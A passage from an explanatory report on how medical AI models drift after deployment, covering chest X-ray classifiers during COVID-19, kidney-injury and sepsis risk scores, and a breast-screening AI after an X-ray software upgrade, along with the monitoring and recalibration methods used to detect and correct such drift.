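For the original 14 questions, the new disease was largely an input-mix shift. The images were unfamiliar, but the correct label for an opacity had not changed. However, hospitals now needed to answer a fifteenth question, whether the patient had COVID-19. Neither retraining on the old labels nor splitting the AUC by finding would have answered it. Somebody first had to define the new category and obtain labels for it, for instance from laboratory tests. Even then, there would be no earlier accuracy figure for comparison. Kore and colleagues mention a more dangerous version of the problem, in which a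 classifier that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal labels a new disease as normal.

The labels for the 14 findings could have drifted as well. A program published in 2019 extracted them from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist in April 2020 wrote that an image was typical of COVID-19 without naming the opacities, the program might have recorded no finding. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect automatic labels too, though their example is the more negative language that doctors use in notes about obese patients. Faulty labels could hide a fall in accuracy or make it look as if accuracy had fallen when it had not.

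A flat AUC may also mean that the drift did no harm to the measured tasks. Kore and colleagues treat it as evidence that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, though they acknowledge that performance metrics cannot be expected to reveal drift that does not affect performance. Their pandemic chart shows that the macro-average AUC can stay almost unchanged despite a large change in the inputs. Because it plots only the average over findings, it does not establish that accuracy fell for any individual finding. Their experiment with an artificial shift between hospital sites provides the evidence that performance on individual diseases can change while the average stays steady.

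### The same months in Boston

*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable study, also retrospective, that tracked each finding through the pandemic at Massachusetts General Hospital. It used 90,581 chest X-ray studies from July 2019 to June 2021. The researchers trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months, used the next three as a reference, and ran it on the following 18 months. A language model extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

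The AUC for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) fell sharply from mid-March 2020 and stayed low, while the AUC for lung opacity rose from May. The averages over all findings fluctuated without a clear trend, so someone monitoring only the averages could easily have missed the lasting decline for cardiomegaly.

Merkow and colleagues found a likely cause in the records attached to the images. Before the pandemic, fewer than 20% of the X-rays were anteroposterior, meaning the beam passed from the patient's front to the back. By mid-2020 the share was over 40%. The heart lies further from the detector in this view and looks larger, so a healthy heart can resemble an enlarged heart seen in the standard view. The classifier may then rank the healthy patient higher, which lowers the AUC. The evidence for this explanation is that the AUC fell as the share of anteroposterior X-rays rose. Measuring the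 AUC separately for each view would be a good test of it.

The researchers' drift score combined three distances from the reference period, measured in the image records, the appearance of the images and the classifier's outputs. They scaled each distance by its normal variation and gave more weight to those that had tracked the AUC in the reference period. They set the alarm threshold at 10, using a method that required no examples of drift. The score crossed this threshold about 27 days after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. It then stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021 because the reference period was fixed. With a moving reference like the one in Ontario, the score would gradually have fallen as the new images became part of the reference.

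Merkow and colleagues also checked how often each finding's AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 85% | 81% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 100% | 100% |

Performance on lung opacity and cardiomegaly moved outside the normal range, improving for one and deteriorating for the other. The score was high both times, and Merkow and colleagues call it a sensitive but not specific indicator of changes in performance. Badea and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using artificially altered images.

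The percentages need some caution. A range of three standard deviations should contain almost every result in stable periods, so 71% for cardiomegaly suggests that three months of reference data understated the normal variation. The AUC for pneumothorax, by contrast, varied so much in the reference period that almost no result could have fallen outside its range. The results also come from overlapping 30-day windows, each starting one day after the last, so hundreds of windows cover only about two dozen separate months.

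### From alarm to repair

Several of the Toronto researchers also worked on *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which studied what a hospital could do after an alarm. It used health records instead of X-rays, with a model that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers had data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and simulated deployment by training on 2010 to 2018 and testing on 2019 and 2020. Their monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs. A single comparison covering the whole pandemic period found no shift, but a 14-day rolling window found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

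Subasri and colleagues retrained the model when the monitor raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule or not retraining at all. The alarm doesn't need labels, but retraining requires knowing which patients died. The researchers used the previous 60 days of data to allow for delays in recording these outcomes. Retraining on longer periods made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier.

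The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUC would have had to fall to 0.56 or below, but it was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups. The 0.44 figure seems more likely to be a misprint. The researchers also tuned the retraining settings, apparently on the same months they used to measure the gain.

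Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts in Britain. They too used past images, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. For each finding, the platform kept a CUSUM of how often the tool reported it, adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and checked for a doubling or halving of the odds. Most findings were stable, but one tool began to report one kind of lung opacity more often and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, and the other began to report more masses in the middle of the chest.

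These charts would have avoided the dilution that Kore and colleagues found in averages. But they track flag rates, and a change in the flag rate could mean either that the tool has become less accurate or that its patients have changed. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance. They could report these results for only one trust, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and nobody had extracted the other trust's data in time. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

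Luis and colleagues also asked clinicians to accept or reject the tools' output in ten sessions over three months. The fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to about 83% at one trust and stayed level at the other. The clinicians may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Less careful checking would undermine the Ontario and Boston studies' method of taking labels from radiologists' reports. The classifiers in those studies had no influence on the reports, but in live use a radiologist may copy the tool's mistake into the report, and a program that extracts labels from it will then count the mistake as correct.

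Some live systems are monitored. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical practice, as Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI*. According to Luis and colleagues, its staff check use, failures, data drift and feedback on daily, weekly and annual schedules.

If hospitals let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, they will lose the usual check of comparing the tool's reading with a human one. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses this prospect in Britain, suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI has called normal. This audit might also help them notice a new disease, if they could describe what they saw instead of choosing from the old list of findings.

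## Hospital risk scores for kidney injury and sepsis

Hospitals also use classifiers that estimate each patient's probability of a complication, and staff act when the estimate passes a threshold, so the scores must be well calibrated and also rank patients correctly. Researchers have tracked the performance of kidney-injury models over nine years of past records, and several teams have evaluated a sepsis alert in use at hundreds of American hospitals.

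### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and many patients develop it while in hospital for something else. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict it, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003. The models included logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. They tested each model on admissions from the following nine years. The study used past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions.

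*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that all seven models kept an AUC of roughly 0.75. Their calibration got worse because they increasingly overpredicted the risk. Over the same years, the share of admissions with a kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. A model that treats age and illness as risk factors may therefore have predicted more injuries while the rate fell.

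The random forest's and the neural network's overprediction stayed small and stable, while the regression models' grew. The first two models' probabilities were also accurate over a range that covered more of the admissions. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the overprediction and the falling rate of kidney injury, a base-rate shift. Differences between model types coincided with changes in how individual predictors related to the outcome.

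### Why the AUC stayed level

A hypothetical example with nearly the same two injury rates shows how this can happen. A model sorts 10,000 admissions a year into four groups and alerts staff to every patient who scores above 15%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in the first year. Some years later, each group has a fifth fewer injuries, perhaps because doctors have stopped prescribing a harmful drug, but the model still gives the same scores.

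| Score | Admissions | Injuries, first year | Injuries, later year | Actual risk, later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5,000 | 150 | 120 | 2.4% |
| 6% | 3,000 | 180 | 144 | 4.8% |
| 16% | 1,500 | 240 | 192 | 12.8% |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 160 | 32% |
| All | 10,000 | 770 | 616 | 6.2% |

The AUC barely changes, from 0.746 to 0.742. The flag rate stays at 20% and recall at 57%, while precision drops from 22% to 17.6%.

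Correcting the scores to match the last column doesn't change how patients rank, so the AUC for the later year stays at 0.742. But it reduces the number of patients who score above 15% from 2,000 to 500. Without the correction, staff receive 1,500 alerts a year for patients whose risk is below the hospital's chosen threshold for acting.

Two measures describe this kind of error. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. In the example, the model predicts 770 injuries in the later year and 616 occur, a ratio of 0.80. Statisticians often express the same comparison as the intercept a in

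log-odds of actual risk = a + log-odds of predicted risk

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). An intercept of zero means that predictions are right on average, and a negative one means that they are too high. Here it is about −0.27.

The calibration slope is the number b in

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

and it measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide to risk prediction in surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too timid. In the kidney example the slope is about 0.96, because the model overstates every group's risk by the same proportion.

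An operator can estimate a and b from recent patients and correct the scores with the formula, without retraining the model. The correction doesn't change the AUC as long as b is positive, so comparing predicted and observed totals is a much better check than the AUC. With 1,000 admissions, the model in the example would predict 77 injuries and about 62 would occur. The standard error is 7.6, so the gap would already be close to significant.

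### When miscalibration matters

The harm from miscalibration depends on how many patients it moves across the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 30% would have flagged the same 500 patients with or without the correction. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) describes a similar real case, in which researchers tracked models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium over several years. The AUCs did not change significantly, but calibration shifted in some of the sepsis and delirium models. A decision curve analysis, which weighs correct flags against false alarms across a range of thresholds, found no loss of clinical usefulness.

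EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe an analysis of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%, so its average prediction rose from 1.4 times the actual rate to 2.7 times. A surgical unit with mediocre results would have looked excellent compared with those predictions.

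It is less clear whether choosing a particular type of model prevents such drift. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also covers deaths within 30 days of admission to the veterans' hospitals. For these deaths, one form of logistic regression that limits the size of its weights drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression instead drifted less than random forests. Logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while the slopes for random forests and another tree-based method were between 0.88 and 0.93.

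The pattern of stable AUC and worsening calibration seems to be common after deployment. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that calibration in deployed clinical systems worsened earlier and more than AUC did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available than with changes in the patients. An operator who finds a calibration problem should therefore check the data supply before assuming the patients have changed. Davis and colleagues recommend updating models when performance drops quickly, not only on a fixed annual or twice-yearly schedule.

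### The Epic Sepsis Model in unfamiliar hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. This first version was a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. It gave each patient a score between 0 and 100, updated every 15 minutes.

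Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

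These results were worse than Epic's own validation had suggested. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several possible reasons. The model used antibiotics as an input, but doctors who prescribe antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. Evaluators had compared its scores with labels that did not come from clinical criteria. The model may also have transferred badly to new hospitals.

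Poor transfer is a different problem from drift, because a model can perform badly at a new hospital from the first day without getting worse. The Michigan result is a single measurement with no earlier figure from the same hospital, so it can't show that the model deteriorated there. To measure drift, researchers have to compare two periods at the same hospital, using the same definition of sepsis.

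Both effects can be substantial. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran Epic's original model at four health systems between 2023 and 2025 using the same definition of sepsis, and its AUC varied between health systems from 0.65 to 0.84. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* shows the effect of time on a different sepsis model, which was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 typical patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms in the later period. This test was also retrospective.

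### More alerts from fewer patients

Michigan paused the Epic alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses had said there were too many. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues discussed the episode in a 2021 letter about dataset shift in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then checked whether the number of alerts had really increased. They collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned each hospital's data to the date of its first COVID-19 case. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day.

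| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert gave an earlier warning than the number of alerts. A week after the first case, that share was already higher than at any time in the previous two months, but the number of alerts was still normal because the hospitals were emptying.

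Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients stayed away. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to 14% without any extra alerts. The rest of the increase, to 21%, came from about 410 additional alerts a day. Those alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker on average. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

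Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the model had become less accurate. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a later review that mentions what is apparently the same episode, attributes the shutdown to the system's failure to adapt to changing patient demographics. The alert counts don't establish that. Even accurate alerts could have been a nuisance, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

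Staff noticed the increase in sepsis alerts because a headline number changed and each additional alert interrupted somebody's work. In the kidney example, more alerts become unnecessary but the total stays at 2,000 a year, so nurses would have little reason to complain. The share of patients with sepsis alerts rose at most large hospitals, but the pattern at small ones was mixed, so a small hospital using the same model might have had nothing unusual to report.

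### What counts as sepsis, and when

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases using rules that combine laboratory results, vital signs and treatments. Dutta and colleagues compared three such rules using the same scores from Epic's revised model. The scores covered 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, between March and August 2024. The model ran without showing its scores to clinicians.

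| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

SEP-1 requires at least two signs of inflammation and organ failure. Sepsis-3, which was used to train the model, requires organ failure and a suspected infection, as indicated by cultures and antibiotics. The Adult Sepsis Event requires a longer course of antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose doctors soon ruled out an infection. If a hospital switched from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event, the model's AUC would fall by nine points, even though neither the model nor the patients had changed. Such a switch is quite possible because a revision of the Adult Sepsis Event is under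 consideration.

The choice of measure also affects which definition looks best. SEP-1 has the highest AUC, but Sepsis-3 has the highest precision across the thresholds, partly because it counts more patients as having sepsis.

The timing of the scores matters as much as the definition of sepsis. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon, the antibiotics raise the patient's score at one, and the patient meets the formal definition at two, an ordinary evaluation counts that score as a successful early warning. According to Dutta and colleagues, when Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's original model using only the scores from before treatment began, its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

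*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from outside evaluations of the original model. The lower figure matches Kamran and colleagues' result, and the higher one matches an evaluation that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. Much of the range may therefore reflect the choice of labels, so an AUC of 0.83 from one year and 0.63 from another would be weak evidence of drift.

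The revised model depends less on treatment that has already begun. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or before the first intravenous antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They write in their discussion that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran a similar analysis with the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the cutoff, and the AUC fell by only one to three points at each site.

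A live alert can also influence the labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if somebody orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing from another cause, the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. If a patient has sepsis but the model doesn't flag it and the doctors don't recognize it, the patient is not counted as a miss. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures. The rate of sepsis at their sites stayed close to its historical level after the new model went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

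### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the earlier criticisms. It uses many decision trees instead of the regression, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues report AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's internal tests at three health systems, while Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

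Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version in live use on 227,091 hospital visits. It outperformed the original at all four health systems, but the results varied widely between them. In the table, "Oregon" means Oregon Health & Science University.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
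| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Scores per patient (median) | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than expected, even if its model was trained on its own data. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but Oregon has higher precision because sepsis is more than three times as common there.

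The 60% recall also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers recall there to about 42%.

Some of the variation probably comes from the mix of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that begins during a hospital stay, which is more common at large specialist centres. Length of stay may matter too. A typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a patient without sepsis at Michigan had many more chances to cross the threshold by accident.

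An overall AUC can depend heavily on this mix, as the Boston figures show. The AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is higher because it includes many easy comparisons between seriously ill inpatients and people with minor complaints. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. If fewer people with minor complaints came in, the overall AUC would probably fall even if the model ranked the admitted patients as well as before.

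False alarms remain a problem for the revised model. In Boston, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged 21% of all visits. Staff would have had to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Precision did not exceed 50% at any threshold. At the four health systems, one in every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low.

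Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC for each week of their study and detected no drift. But the study lasted less than six months, compared with nine years for the kidney-injury models, and a weekly AUC would not have shown a change in calibration. Dutta and colleagues describe the model's calibration as relatively poor to begin with, and note that a score of 60 did not correspond to a 60% risk of sepsis.

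## A breast-screening system after an X-ray software update

A classifier can also drift because somebody upgrades the equipment that supplies its inputs. At NHS Grampian, the public health service around Aberdeen, Scotland, new software on the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women that an AI system would have called back for tests. A group led by Clarisse de Vries found this in a 2023 retrospective study of stored images. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers report on GEMINI, a later study that used a newer version of the system in live screening.

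In breast screening, the recall rate is the share of women called back for tests, so it is a kind of flag rate. It differs from statistical recall, the share of cancers that a reader flags, which doctors call sensitivity.

### A threshold that recalled half the women

The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two people read each woman's X-rays, and if they disagree, a third decides. The AI system is Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. It gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers ran it on X-rays of 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019.

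At the supplier's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service actually recalled. But its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the threshold was in the wrong place. The supplier had trained and tested Mia on machines from four manufacturers, and *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) covered 275,900 mammograms. However, nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the model that Grampian used, so the problem up to this point was poor transfer to new equipment rather than drift.

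The supplier used data from 16,204 of the screening visits to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938. The researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold and found that it jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. Information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old version throughout.

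| | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Healthy women the first reader did not recall | 95.1% | 95.6% |

If the women screened after the upgrade had been less healthy, the human readers' recall rate should have risen too. Mia itself did not change during the study.

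### Why the scores moved

Software on an X-ray machine turns the detector's readings into the image that readers see. An upgrade that changes the sharpness or contrast causes an input-mix shift. The classifier receives different numbers for the same breast and may give it a different score. Suppose a healthy woman's score rises from 0.20 to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.2938, she would be recalled under the new software but not under the old. If other women's scores rise in the same way, their ranking hardly changes, so the AUC within each version stays about the same.

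The upgrade included several enhancements, and the researchers did not establish which one changed the scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Kheiron, showed in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that sharpness alone can have such an effect. They trained their own cancer classifier and simulated an upgrade by sharpening the images from one scanner, which suddenly changed the balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

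In Grampian the scores rose, which caused a conspicuous rise in recalls. An upgrade that lowered scores would be more dangerous. The recall rate would fall, which a screening service might welcome, and the missed cancers would be discovered only later.

### How averaging dilutes the jump

Only 18% of the women in the retrospective study had their X-rays after an upgrade. If the recall rate was 10% under the old software and 30% under the new, the study's overall rate would be 13.7%, barely above the highest monthly rate under the old version.

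A monthly average across machines would also make the change harder to see, because the upgrades happened at different times. With five equally busy machines, each upgrade would raise the average by four points, from 10% to 14%, then 18% and so on. An operator could mistake this for a gradual change in the women attending. The mobile unit handled only about 2% of the women, so upgrading it alone would have raised the average by about 0.4 points.

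The service's final recall rate could reveal even less of the problem. If Mia replaced the second reader, a third reader would review the cases where Mia and the first reader disagreed, and would probably reject most of the unnecessary recalls. The number of women called back might then change little, while the third readers' workload grew sharply. The operator therefore needs to track Mia's own recommendations separately for each machine and software version.

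This requires recording the software version used for each image, and there can be many versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists nine from Hologic machines alone in one collection of mammograms.

### A threshold for each software version

The supplier then calculated separate thresholds, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. The researchers tested them on 45,444 women whose data had not been used in the calibration.

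| | Preset threshold | Version-specific thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, out of 303 found at screening | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Share of flagged women with cancer | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

With the new thresholds, Mia made 16,033 fewer recall recommendations than with the preset one but missed 21 more cancers. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first human reader, although it also found 16 more cancers.

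A service could not have set the second threshold immediately after the upgrade, because that required confirmed cancers imaged with the new software. The whole study had only 66 of these, and the supplier received 35 extra cases from one machine to make the threshold less sensitive to noise.

Roschewitz and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need labels. It replaces each new score s with

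s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

where F_new(s) is the share of recent scores at or below s, and F_ref⁻¹ finds the score with the same share below it in the old data. A score higher than 90% of recent scores becomes the score that was higher than 90% of the old ones. In their tests, images from 250 women were enough to restore the balance between sensitivity and false alarms. The correction runs separately for each scanner, so an upgrade to one doesn't affect the others.

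The method assumes that cancer is about as common as before and that the classifier still ranks women as well as it did. Like the batch rescaling described earlier, it can hide drift, because it keeps the recall rate close to its old value however the scores change. An operator would also have to monitor the uncorrected scores.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system on stored images, where it recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% on an older Hologic model. The researchers then ran the system at two London screening services without letting it influence care. The initial thresholds came from images that were several years old, and the researchers adjusted them by hand, using the recall rate as a guide.

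After about two weeks, the system's recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Kelly and colleagues raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. Its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both services, so the gap at the second service was still well above the target. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. Large weekly variation made drift hard to detect, and a recall rate alone can't show how many cancers a higher threshold misses.

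### Cancers that surface between screenings

A service can count recalls within days, but it may take years to learn which cancers it missed. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, screening finds cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more develop an interval cancer within three years.

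Bennett, Sellars and Moss (2011), in *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme*, counted these cancers among women screened between 1997 and 2003. The rates were 0.55 per 1,000 women in the first year after a normal result, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. Fewer than a fifth of the three-year total had therefore appeared within a year of screening.

The official guidance *Breast screening* estimates that 80% of interval cancers were not visible at the previous screening, and that most of the others showed only subtle signs. A service therefore has to detect a small rise in missed cancers among a much larger number that readers could not have seen. The retrospective study recorded 156 interval cancers, or about 52 for each year of screening. A 20% increase would add about ten a year, but the yearly count already varies by chance with a standard deviation of about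 seven. Reviewing the old images to see which cancers were visible takes still longer. Because of COVID-19, Grampian's readers had not yet classified 70 of the 156.

Waiting for these labels can greatly change the measured accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers found at screening, the Google system's sensitivity was 91%. When they followed the women for 39 months and included interval cancers and those found at the next screening, it was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The early figure overestimates sensitivity because it leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, while the later one may underestimate it because some of the added cancers may not have been visible in the original images.

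The delay also hides benefits. With the version-specific thresholds, Mia would have flagged 47 of 138 women who later developed interval cancers. An evaluation that ended at screening would have counted all 47 flags as false alarms.

### Images that never reached the AI

GEMINI used version 3 of Mia in Grampian between February and October 2023. Of the 17,421 women who attended, 93 opted out and 175 needed repeat images for technical reasons. The images of 4,992 of the remaining 17,153 women (29.1%) never reached the AI because an old coding error ended a mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the system then failed to send the images. Mia also did not read 1,260 of the other examinations (10.4%) because they fell outside its permitted uses. The final analysis covered 10,889 women, 63% of the 17,153.

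No accuracy figure for the images that Mia read could have revealed the IT fault. The women affected by the fault were much like the others, with human readers finding cancer in 10.2 per 1,000 of them and 10.3 per 1,000 of the rest. But an operator could detect such a fault without labels by comparing, for each machine, the number of AI results each day with the number of women screened.

The examinations that Mia did not read may be less typical. The reported detection rates suggest that they included about 19 cancers, or 15 per 1,000, compared with 9.7 per 1,000 in the final analysis. With so few cases, the gap may be due to chance. The share of examinations excluded can also change. In the retrospective study, the supplier's recommended exclusions removed only 3.9%.

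Two people still read every woman's images in GEMINI, so women whose AI results were missing still received standard care. A service that replaced one of those readers with AI would need a second person to read the images whenever the AI returned no result. Kelly and colleagues also identify this backup as a requirement for using AI in the British programme.

### More cancers found with frozen machines

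In the live part of GEMINI, Mia provided an extra check after the human readers had made their decision. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 women whom Mia had flagged but the human readers had not. They recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer, including seven with invasive tumours. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by 10.4%. One in five of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same proportion as in routine screening.

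The extra review raised the recall rate by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. De Vries and colleagues also simulated a combined system in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need to return. This kept the 10.4% gain in detection, lowered the recall rate by 0.8% and reduced the number of human readings by up to 31%. These reductions are less certain than the extra cancers detected because the human readers never worked in this way.

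Incomplete coverage reduced the benefit to the whole programme. Routine screening found roughly 175 cancers among all 17,153 women, so 11 more is an increase of about 6%. At the same rate of extra detection, Mia might have found four or five more cancers among the women affected by the IT fault. Results on interval cancers are not yet available, so the study can't determine the overall sensitivity of either Mia or the human readers.

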